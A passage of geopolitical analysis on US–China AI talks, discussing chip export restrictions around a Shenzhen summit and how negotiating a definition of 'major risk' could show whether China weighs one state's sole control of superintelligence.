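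The dialogue can do less to correct mistaken beliefs about intentions. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. After the summit, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". Chinese officials will probably, and rightly, give more weight to such policies than to anything Americans say in the dialogue.

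Talks between the United States and China barely address whether either side grasps the strategic importance of superintelligence. The two governments have talked about accidents, hackers and runaway systems, as the Americans tried to do in Geneva in 2024. They could spend years on these subjects without discussing what a state could do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. The proposed definition of "major risk" offers the best opportunity to raise the question, because negotiators would have to decide which risks to include. If a Chinese negotiator asked to include one country's sole control of superintelligence, the Americans would have much better evidence of Chinese awareness than speeches about robots provide.
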